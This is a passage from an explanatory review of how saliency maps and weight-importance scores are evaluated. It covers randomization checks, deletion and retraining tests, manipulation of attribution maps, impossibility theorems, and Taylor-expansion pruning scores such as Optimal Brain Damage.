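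These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the weights altogether, which Adebayo and colleagues had themselves withdrawn. They are weaker evidence against the narrower finding about the upper layers, because Yona and Greenfeld used for comparison either an entirely random network or one that had learned another task, never one in which only the upper layers were random. They also compared the maps by eye.

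Their objection also does not explain why the plain gradient passed the original test. If a correct map of an MNIST digit looks the same before and after training, the plain gradient should have failed along with Guided Backpropagation.

### Noisy maps pass easily

One solution to the puzzle is that the plain gradient is noisy. Binder and colleagues showed that the similarity measures reward noise whether or not it has anything to do with the network. For a patch of two maps A and B, SSIM contains the product

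(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each map within the patch, C₁ and C₂ are small constants, and σ_AB is the covariance, which measures whether the two maps rise and fall together. Independent noise has a covariance of zero, so the second factor is close to zero. Binder and colleagues proved that, excluding maps with negative covariance, no map can be expected to do better than independent noise. The same holds for Spearman correlation and mean squared difference.

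A random-number generator would thus get the best possible result in a test of whether an explanation depends on the network. It would be easy to catch because it gives a different map each time for the same network and image. The noise in a gradient is harder to catch. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary from place to place much as noise does, but they are a fixed function of the weights and the image, so computing the map twice gives the same speckle. Randomizing the weights produces a new speckle, which lowers the similarity between the maps whether or not the original speckle was informative.

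The randomization test also ranked methods differently from a test of faithfulness. Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, blurred the patches with the highest scores, and measured how far each network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although Guided Backpropagation did worse than all three under randomization. Blurring is also flawed, because it produces images unlike those in the training data, but it does test the trained network that people want explained.

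### What randomization leaves unchanged

Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are random. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g is the upper ones. If φ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel whatever g is, so the pixel should score near zero both before and after g is randomized. They tested this on VGG-16 by randomizing the layers above the twelfth. In the LRP maps, a lake surface and a lawn remained irrelevant under all five random draws, while the outlines of a fish and of a person's fingers remained visible.

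Large activations also tend to survive randomization. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups of inputs of equal size, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. When the first group contributes a positive amount, the chance that the second contributes more is at most about 3%. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the output, and any map that tracks the output, even when the layers above them are random.

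Some networks also route information around the randomized layer. In a ResNet, a skip connection copies the activations past a group of layers and adds them to the group's output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the top of a 34-layer ResNet, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores. The LRP map also changed very little, which is correct because the function it explains had barely changed.

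The point about skip connections does not affect the original experiments, because Inception v3 and the small MNIST networks have none. The other two points do affect the early steps of cascading randomization, when the lower layers are still intact. They do less to explain why a Guided Backpropagation map resembles the image when every layer is random, since by then φ holds nothing that the network learned.

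Binder and colleagues accept that randomizing the weights should change an explanation. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomization changes the explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, because beyond a certain point a larger change may only mean a noisier map.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revised the test in response to such criticisms in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their Smooth Model Parameter Randomisation Test averages each explanation over noisy copies of the input before comparing, which reduces the effect of noise on the result. Their Efficient version randomizes the whole network at once and, instead of comparing two maps, measures how much more complex the explanation becomes. They reason that a random function should have a more complex explanation than a trained one. An explanation that is pure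 noise gets no credit under this version, because it is about as complex before the randomization as after it.

### Results on text

The findings for images do not carry over directly to language. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared the usual Integrated Gradients score with a version that leaves out the multiplier x − x′ and keeps only the averaged gradient. On Inception, the maps without the multiplier looked random by the third step of cascading randomization, while those with it still resembled the image. Leaving out the multiplier also cut SSIM by about half.

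They then ran the same test on BERT, a transformer language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of movie-review sentences. Here both forms changed as soon as the randomization began. Their median cosine similarity to the original scores was close to 0, on a scale where 1 means two lists point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated.

The difference comes from how people read the scores. Pixel brightness is visible, so multiplying by it makes the picture itself appear in the map. The individual numbers in a word's embedding mean nothing to a reader, so people usually add up the products for each word. The positive and negative products then largely cancel, which removes most of the input's imprint.

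Part of the contrast also comes from the choice of measure. The images scored high on SSIM, whereas cosine similarity takes account of signs. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also computed signed rank correlations, which were near zero for images and had a median near zero for text. As in the dispute over Integrated Gradients, the signed scores depend on the weights in both cases, but the visible outline persists in images.

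They advise looking at a map both with and without the multiplier to see how much of its structure comes from the input. But without the multiplier, the scores no longer add up to the change in the network's output.

### Random networks and other interpretability methods

Other kinds of explanation can also look plausible for a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

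The paper applies the name to any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to have no relevant mechanism, and it collects examples from several branches of interpretability:

- **Probes** are small classifiers that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. They can do so with high accuracy even when the network is random.
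- **Sparse autoencoders** are additional networks that re-express activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Heap and colleagues (2025) found apparently interpretable features in transformers that nobody had trained.
- **Circuits** are subsets of a network's components that reproduce a behavior on their own. In small models, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found many incompatible circuits for the same behavior, including in random networks.

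The remedy that the paper proposes is a statistical test. One chooses a number T that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe, and computes it for the trained network. One then repeats the whole analysis on B random networks of the same design. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just enough for the usual threshold of 0.05.

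The paper tested this on probes, using 100 random networks in each experiment. In the first, probes used BERT's activations to predict whether a movie review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions of BERT. Probes can do well on a random network because it still gives each word its own vector. The average over a review therefore records which words it contains, and the probe itself can learn that "dreadful" suggests a negative review.

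In the second experiment, the probes predicted parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The paper stresses that this does not mean the other layers lack part-of-speech information. Much of that information is already available in each word's representation and survives a pass through random layers.

The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160m, a small language model, encodes geography. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations on their names. The random networks kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the probes predicted location clearly better from the trained model than from the random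 networks, which is evidence that the trained layers add geographic information to the embeddings.

The three experiments illustrate how much the choice of random network matters. The first two randomize everything, which tests whether training made any difference, while the third keeps the embeddings, which tests what the later layers contribute.

This test is also harder to pass with noise than the one for saliency maps. A saliency map only had to change when the network or its labels were randomized, and noise changes more than anything else. To pass this test, an explanation has to fit the trained network better than equivalent explanations fit random networks, and a meaningless explanation would fit them all equally badly.

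Even if an explanation beats the random networks, other explanations may also be possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a system that copies an input of 0 or 1 to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only B. Showing that the system uses both requires intervening on them separately. If A is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the system outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0.

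### What a failure or a pass licenses

A saliency method that fails a randomization test cannot support conclusions about whatever the test randomized. Guided Backpropagation fails on the upper layers, which turn features into a decision between classes. Its map may still show which details the lower layers respond to, but it isn't evidence of why the network scored "beagle" above "basset hound". If a method fails only on absolute values, that is a reason to distrust the picture and go back to the signed scores. Adebayo and colleagues add that a map that doesn't depend on the weights may still reflect the network's architecture, since even untrained convolutional networks can be useful for tasks such as removing noise from images. Such a map helps only with questions about the architecture.

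Passing the randomization test shows much less than failing it, because a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong. Grad-CAM passes, but it can highlight a position that has no effect on the class score. Suppose the last convolutional layer has a single filter with an activation of 4 at each of two positions, and the class score is the activation at the first position. The gradient is 1 at the first position and 0 at the second, so the filter's weight is their average, 1/2, and the map shows 2 at both. If a random weight of −1 multiplies the first activation, the filter's weight becomes −1/2 and the map goes blank. The map has changed completely, as the test requires, but the original map gave the unused position the same value as the one that determined the class score.

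A stricter comparison with random networks could catch such errors. For saliency methods, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using the correlation between the saliency scores and the measured effects of interventions as the test statistic T.

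## Whether the highlighted inputs matter to the prediction

The most direct way to check a saliency map is to remove the inputs it highlights and run the network again. In a deletion test, researchers replace pixels a few percent at a time, highest-scoring first, with an uninformative value such as the average color. They record how fast the network's accuracy, or its probability for the class, falls, and take a faster fall as a sign of a better map. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so a faster rise is better.

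### Deletion creates unfamiliar inputs

A network may fail on a photograph with thousands of blanked-out pixels because the image is unlike anything in the training data, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the images, so most of the original drop came from their unfamiliarity.

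The replacement value also affects the result. *Illusion of Explainability* (2026) tested a network that identifies crops from satellite measurements in several spectral bands. Lower deletion scores are better, and one ranking of the bands scored 0.074 when zeros replaced the removed bands and 0.225 when averages did. Zeros made the ranking look much more accurate, but they produced combinations of values that were absent from the network's training data.

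Integrated Gradients has a similar problem when it computes its scores, because its straight path from the baseline to the input can pass through unfamiliar inputs. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) compared that path with one that follows data from real people. The gradient's average length was 2.81 on the straight path and 1.12 on the path through real data. Its variance from step to step was also nearly ten times as large on the straight path (0.87 against 0.09). Gradients from regions without data can therefore make up much of the score.

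### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network after each removal, a method called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average color, and trained five new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the new networks are still accurate, the removed pixels held little useful information that the remaining pixels lacked. For comparison, the researchers also removed pixels at random and by an edge detector's ranking, neither of which depends on the network.

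"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad all did worse than removing pixels at random, on every collection and at every level of removal. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps from noisy copies of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of those maps.

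Squaring a single map, without averaging, brought the three basic methods slightly above random. Since squaring doesn't change the order of absolute values, the signs probably explain part of the poor result. A signed ranking removes pixels with large negative scores last, although the network may respond strongly to them.

ROAR tests retrained networks rather than the one that produced the map, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR therefore says more about which features matter in the dataset than about which matter to a particular model. The two can differ greatly when inputs are redundant. Suppose a classifier relies on pixel A, ignores an exact copy of it, B, and makes slight use of the other pixels. A correct ranking puts A first and B last. Removing the top half of the pixels leaves B in every image, and a new network can learn to use it. Removing half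 the pixels at random from each image deletes both A and B in about a quarter of the images. The correct ranking would therefore score worse on ROAR than a random one.

An input can matter to the network even if it carries no information about the label by itself. If x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise, the network x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. Deleting x₂ leaves the noise in the prediction.

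Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset to justify retraining. Only four of its 16 inputs carried a signal, and all 16 shared a source of noise. When the researchers removed the other 12 inputs first, the original linear model quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models did not lose accuracy until the four were affected. The researchers treat the early fall as an error caused by testing without retraining. But a model fitted to such data can use the 12 inputs to cancel the noise, so the fall may correctly show that the original model depends on them.

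*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a new cue. If a map traces the outline of a beagle, deleting those pixels leaves a beagle-shaped gap, which the network can learn to recognize. Random removal leaves no such gap, which might help explain why it was so hard to beat.

Critics have also found that ROAR favors smooth maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than the paper's own method on a set of small photographs, but the difference disappeared once the researchers smoothed their own maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias toward blurry maps in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. A plausible reason is that neighboring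 pixels carry much the same information, so removing a whole patch destroys more of it than removing scattered pixels. In Hooker and colleagues' example images, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did appear to remove whole objects.

The two kinds of test can give different results for the same ranking. In *Illusion of Explainability*, the ranking of spectral bands did well in deletion tests on the trained network, but when the researchers trained new networks on only five bands, the five highest-ranked ones were not the best choice. The deletion test is more relevant to why an existing network made a prediction, even though it gives the network unfamiliar inputs. ROAR is more useful for deciding which measurements to collect for the next network.

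### Ten genes in a tumor classifier

In *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, Grundy (2026) dealt with unfamiliar inputs differently, by comparing removals of equal size. Grundy trained a network to distinguish 33 types of tumor from the expression (activity) of 60,660 genes. The network classified 93.1% of new samples correctly. Grundy then replaced the values of the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumor type and measured how much the classification margin fell. This margin is usually the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The scores are logits, the network's outputs before the softmax.

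| Ranking used to pick the ten genes | Fall in the margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input | 28.6 |
| Attributions from an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average expression | 17.1 |
| Plain gradient | less than 1 |
| Random genes with matched expression | less than 1 |

Replacing ten random genes had almost no effect, so the large falls are not just a reaction to altered data. But the ranking from the untrained network had about 70% of the effect of gradient times input, and ranking by average expression, which involves no network, had 60%. The most active genes in a tumor often indicate the organ it comes from. For example, a highly active albumin gene suggests the liver, which makes large amounts of that protein. Any method that multiplies by the input will tend to rank such genes highly, whether or not the network has learned anything.

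The plain gradient did worst in the removal test, no better than random genes, although it had been among the best methods in the randomization tests on images. Gradient times input, which had given mixed results in those tests, did better here than the plain gradient. A likely reason is that the plain gradient ignores how active a gene is. The output may be very sensitive to a gene that is almost silent in a given tumor, but replacing that gene's value changes the output little. Binder and colleagues found a similar conflict for Guided Backpropagation in their blurring test on photographs.

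Grundy also checked whether the genes made biological sense. The top genes from gradient times input matched 54 known patterns of gene activity, compared with an average of 14.9 for random genes with matched expression. Rankings by average expression and by untrained networks also produced significant matches that fitted the tissue, so a biologist could not have identified the trained network's ranking from these matches alone. The top genes also varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Their average Jaccard index was 0.23, which means that two lists of equal length would share about 37% of their genes.

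### Shifting every input by a constant

Other researchers have built cases in which the map changes but the prediction does not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, began with a change in how images are encoded. One network classified handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. If a unit computes w·x + b and every input moves by m, the new bias is b − w·m, because

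w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Two digit classifiers can have the same weights but different first-layer biases, chosen to cancel a constant shift in the second network's input. All later layers then receive the same numbers, so the two networks give the same output for every digit. Their plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps are also the same, but their gradient-times-input maps differ. For example, the function 2x − 1 outputs 5 at x = 3, where gradient times input is 2 × 3 = 6. If the input is shifted by −3, to 0, the adjusted function 2x + 5 still outputs 5, but gradient times input is 0.

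The Integrated Gradients maps also changed when the baseline was zero, which is black in the first encoding and white in the second. They did not change when the baseline was the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value shifted with the images. The researchers then added a checkerboard to every image, and it appeared in the maps for every uniform baseline they tried. They could also choose the shift so that a hand-drawn cat appeared in the map of a digit.

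These results are less damaging to Integrated Gradients than they look, because the score depends only on differences from the baseline. A user who knows how the data were processed can add the checkerboard to the baseline too, which leaves the score unchanged. In many datasets, though, zero has no special meaning, so a score measured against a zero baseline depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

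### Small changes to the image or the network

Maps can also change when the input barely changes. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) is an early study of how much explanations can differ between nearly identical images. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) used almost invisible changes to an image to turn its map into an arbitrary target picture, while the network's probabilities for all classes stayed approximately the same.

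This is possible because a function can be almost straight while its slope varies widely. For example, f(x) = x + 0.001 × sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001. Moving x from 0 to about 0.003 changes the output by only about 0.003, but the slope, 1 + cos(1000x), falls from 2 to 0. The 2019 paper proves that the distance between the images and the curvature of the network's output limit how much the map can change, so smoother functions are harder to manipulate.

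These changes are deliberate, so a saliency map of an unaltered photograph may still be informative. In the sine example, the gradient is also accurate at both points, but only for steps much smaller than 0.003.

Someone who controls the network can change its saliency maps without changing the images or its predictions on them. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that this is possible because real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Suppose x₂ is a corner pixel that is black, with value 0, in every photograph. The functions x₁ and x₁ + 100x₂ agree on all the data, but the gradient with respect to x₂ is 0 for the first and 100 for the second. The paper proves that, in general, one can choose the derivatives freely in every direction that leads away from the data, while keeping the predictions on the data the same. A company could use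 this to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute from an auditor who checks only the model's predictions and saliency maps.

### Adding one function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a way to change the map without changing the probabilities for any input at all. Let fᵢ be the logit for class i, let pᵢ be its probability, and add the same function g(x) to every logit. Then

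∇(fᵢ + g) = ∇fᵢ + ∇g

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) = pᵢ

Adding the same function g of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g) cancels in the softmax. But it changes each logit's gradient by ∇g, which can be anything. If g is 100 times the brightness of a corner pixel, that corner will dominate the logit's saliency map for every class. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this on VGG19, an image classifier. Maps computed from the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the class, while maps computed from its probabilities did not change.

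Explaining the difference between two logits, such as "beagle" minus "basset hound", avoids the problem because g cancels there too. Another option is the gradient of the log-probability, ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ, where the added ∇g cancels because the probabilities sum to 1. But this gradient approaches zero when the network is nearly certain, so it can be least informative for the most confident predictions.

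For deletion tests, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the fall in probability or accuracy, because a fall in a single logit may come from g. Grundy's margin also avoids this problem, because g cancels in a difference between logits.

The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly rule out an arbitrary g. Yet the logit gradients of ordinary networks tend to follow the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. To test this, they trained networks on small photographs with an additional objective that brought this implicit model closer to the data. The gradients became more structured and more informative, and making the implicit model worse had the opposite effect. If they are right, a logit map for "beagle" partly shows what is typical of beagle photographs, which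 may not be what distinguishes a beagle from a basset hound.

### Planted features

Another approach is to train a network so that researchers know what it relies on, as in the experiments with rectangles and circles beside digits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses backdoored networks, which give a fixed answer whenever an image contains a certain trigger, such as a small patch. A correct map of that answer should therefore highlight the trigger.

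The results depended heavily on choices that papers often don't state. Grad-CAM and related methods did better when they explained probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients did better with logits. Plain-gradient methods varied widely between the two but generally located the trigger better with logits, and they consistently needed absolute values. The weakness that Srinivas and Fleuret proved therefore does not make logits the worse choice in practice. A trigger is also unusually easy to locate because it is compact and determines the prediction by itself, whereas ordinary predictions may depend on many weak cues spread over the image.

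Planted features can also separate what a model uses from what the data contain. *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (2026) set up 104 prediction tasks with planted sets of genes. Masking the ten genes that Integrated Gradients ranked highest changed the model's predictions 2.34 times as much (95% confidence interval 2.04 to 2.69) as masking the top ten from a standard statistical test. That test identifies genes whose activity differs between groups of patients and doesn't use the model, so the attributions added information about the model itself.

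### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what one can infer from a score in general. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

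The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about. A black image usually satisfies this.
- The possible models include functions that behave in any way the user wants to test near the input and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

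Under these assumptions, a user who looks at a feature's score to guess between any two ways the model might respond to small changes in that feature, such as rising or falling, isn't guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. The guaranteed chance of being right when the output rises and the guaranteed chance when it falls add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. Model A is x. Model B is 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for each, even though raising x slightly above 1 increases A and decreases B. Model C is 1 − x up to x = 0.5 and x after that. It behaves like A near the input, but its score is 0 because it equals 1 at both ends. An applicant who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would improve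 a bank model's prediction needs the slope near their current income, but the score combines that slope with the slopes all the way back to the baseline.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce models like B and C. In response, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for the simple family axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of the score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time at x = 1. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tried to predict the effect from the scores. One task was to predict whether increasing or decreasing the feature would give the higher output. The other was to find features to which the output was unusually sensitive, as one would when checking whether a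 diagnosis depends on a watermark in an X-ray.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better on images. However, the image test was demanding because it treated each pixel as a separate feature. People usually read a saliency map by region, and a map might identify an important region even if it is useless for single pixels.

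Despite the theorem, most methods recover a linear model's behavior exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that for small enough changes to the input, the plain gradient reliably identifies whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods can still fail. For larger changes, one can run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. By the paper's formula, five random trials have a 92% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms. Testing ten features that may act together takes roughly 20,000 trials, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

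Scoring features one by one can fail even in very simple models when the features act together. If an output is 1 only when two inputs are both present, removing either one lowers it by 1, and so does removing both. No pair of scores can predict all three effects by addition, because each input would need a score of 1 and the two scores would also need to add up to 1. A single score of 1 for the pair would be correct. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that scoring groups can succeed where scoring individual features fails. The paper proposes networks that learn the groups during training and base their predictions on them.

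## How a weight's importance is estimated from gradients

As with pixels, one can test a weight's importance score by removing the weight, usually by setting it to zero and measuring how much the loss rises. The main gradient scores all come from the Taylor expansion of this rise and differ in which terms they keep.

### One expansion, several scores

If each weight wᵢ changes by a small amount δᵢ, the loss L changes by approximately

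Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ (over pairs i ≠ j) hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to weight i. The curvature hᵢᵢ is how fast that gradient changes as weight i changes, and hᵢⱼ is how fast it changes as another weight, j, changes. These second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. The expansion omits higher-order terms, which may be large when the weights change a lot.

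Removing weight i alone means setting δᵢ to −wᵢ and every other δ to zero. This gives

change in L ≈ −gᵢwᵢ + ½hᵢᵢwᵢ²

The common scores are parts of this expression or close relatives of it:

| Score | Formula | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude | \|g\| | How much the loss changes per unit of a very small change in the weight |
| Weight times gradient | −gw, \|gw\| or (gw)² | How much the loss changes if the weight is removed, to first order |
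| Optimal Brain Damage | ½hw² | How much the loss rises if the weight is removed after training has reached a minimum |
| Fisher score | F, the average squared gradient of the log-probability | How fast the network's predictions shift as the weight changes slightly |
| Fisher score times squared weight | ½Fw² | How far the predictions shift if the weight is removed |

Gradient magnitude ignores how far a weight has to move to reach zero. A weight of 0.001 with a gradient of 5 ranks above a weight of 2 with a gradient of 1, although the first-order estimates of how much the loss changes when they are removed are 0.005 and 2. Multiplying the gradient by the weight corrects this. SNIP (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2019), a method for pruning networks before training, uses the same product.

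The first-order estimate can be negative, which means that removing the weight should lower the loss. Molchanov and colleagues therefore square it, so that a part counts as important if removing it would change the loss a lot in either direction.

The Fisher score estimates a weight's effect on the network's predictions rather than on its errors. If one weight w changes by a small amount δ, the predicted distribution moves away from the original by approximately ½Fδ², measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far apart two probability distributions are. Setting δ to −w, which makes the weight zero, gives the last row of the table.

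### Two weights at a minimum

Training pushes a network toward a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero. Suppose a network has only two weights, A and B, and its loss is

L = ½ × 4 × (A − 0.5)² + ½ × 0.04 × (B − 5)²

The minimum is at A = 0.5 and B = 5. The scores there are:

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Weight times gradient | 0 | 0 |
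| Curvature | 4 | 0.04 |
| ½ × curvature × weight² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual rise in the loss on removal | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing either weight increases the loss by the same amount. B scores ten times higher than A by magnitude, while A scores a hundred times higher than B by curvature. Both scores that use the gradient itself are zero. Only the product of curvature and squared weight is right, and it is exact here because the loss is quadratic and has no term that combines the two weights.

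Le Cun and colleagues used this product in *Optimal Brain Damage*, deriving it from the Taylor expansion under three assumptions: training has reached a minimum, the higher-order terms are negligible, and the effects of deleting several weights add up. The third assumption let them avoid computing most of the Hessian, which had 6.5 million entries even for their small network. A backward pass much like the ordinary one gives the remaining second derivatives with about as much computation as a gradient takes.

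"Optimal Brain Damage" tested the score on a network that read handwritten digits. Deleting weights in order of this score raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first, and random deletion raised it too much to fit on the same graph. The sum of the scores predicted the actual loss well until about 800 weights, or 30%, were gone. After that, the interactions and the higher-order terms became too large to ignore.

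The scores can be wrong when weights interact. For example, if the loss is ½(a − b)² and a = b = 1, removing either weight alone raises the loss from 0 to ½, so adding their scores predicts a rise of 1 for removing both. But removing both leaves the loss at 0, because the weights had only been canceling each other.

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept all the second derivatives. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, can also adjust the remaining weights after a deletion, which in this example means moving b to 0 after a is deleted. They reported that magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage often remove the wrong weights. The full matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is too large to use for a modern language model because its size grows with the square of the number of weights.

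### Combining examples

The loss on a dataset is the average of the losses on its examples, so its gradient is the average of their gradients. Suppose a weight has a gradient of +3 on one example and −3 on another. The average is 0, the average absolute value is 3, and the average square is 9. If the weight is 0.1, removing it should lower the first loss by about 0.3 and raise the second by about 0.3. The signed average correctly predicts no first-order change in the average loss, but it doesn't show that the model's predictions on both examples depend on the weight.

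At a minimum of the training loss, every weight's gradients on the individual training examples sum to zero, even if none of them is zero.

Averaging squared gradients instead of absolute gradients also gives more influence to rare, large gradients. If one weight has a gradient of 10 on one example in a hundred and 0 on the others, and another has a gradient of 1 on every example, their average absolute gradients are 0.1 and 1, but both have an average squared gradient of 1.

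A first-order score can work near a minimum by averaging squares. The average of (gw)² over the examples is w² times the average of g². If the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, the average of g² is a Fisher score, F. The first-order score is then Fw², which ranks single weights exactly as ½Fw² does, although ½Fw² comes from a second-order term of the expansion.

Molchanov and colleagues applied a version of this score to whole convolutional filters. They put a multiplier fixed at 1 after each filter, much like Mozer and Smolensky's coefficient. The derivative of the loss with respect to this multiplier equals the sum of gw over the filter's weights. They squared the derivative for each batch and averaged the squares over batches. To check the score, they removed filters one at a time and measured the change in loss. On the image classifier ResNet-101, the rank correlation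 between the score and the measured change was 0.965, compared with 0.587 for a score based on the size of the filter's weights. On DenseNet-201, another classifier, the correlations were 0.932 and 0.300.

The result depended on where the multiplier was placed. Many image networks follow a filter with batch normalization, which rescales the filter's outputs to a standard average and spread. In the first layer of each block of a smaller ResNet, the estimate's correlation with the measured effect of removing a filter was 0.955 when the multiplier came after normalization and 0.275 when it came before. This is probably because normalization undoes any small rescaling of the filter, so the derivative is close to zero even when the filter is important.

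The importance of a group of weights can be estimated by adding their gradient-times-weight products and squaring the sum, or by squaring each product and then adding. If two weights have products of 2 and −2, the first method gives 0 and the second gives 8. Adding first is the correct first-order estimate for removing both weights at once. But Molchanov and colleagues found that it correlated very poorly with the measured effect for large groups, because the averaged gradients approach zero as training converges. They squared first when they worked directly with weights rather than multipliers.

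### The true and the empirical Fisher

The Fisher score averages squared gradients of the log-probability of a label. The true Fisher score draws the labels from the network's predicted probabilities, while the empirical Fisher score uses the correct labels in the dataset.

Suppose a classifier with two classes and one weight gives "beagle" a probability of 0.9, and suppose the gradient of the log-probability is 0.1 for "beagle" and −0.9 for "basset hound". The true Fisher score weights the two squares by their probabilities:

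0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

If the photograph shows a beagle, the empirical score is 0.1² = 0.01, nine times smaller than the other score. Averaged over many such photographs, the two scores would agree if exactly 90% showed beagles. If the network has learned its training photographs so well that all of them show beagles, the empirical score is too low.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, criticize the common use of the empirical Fisher as an estimate of the true Fisher. The two converge if the model can represent the real distribution of labels and there is enough data relative to the model's size, but neither condition is likely to hold for a large network. High accuracy does not guarantee a good approximation either. In one set of examples, the empirical Fisher was close to the true Fisher for a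 classifier with 73% accuracy whose assumptions fitted the data, but could be far off for classifiers with at least 85% accuracy whose assumptions did not.

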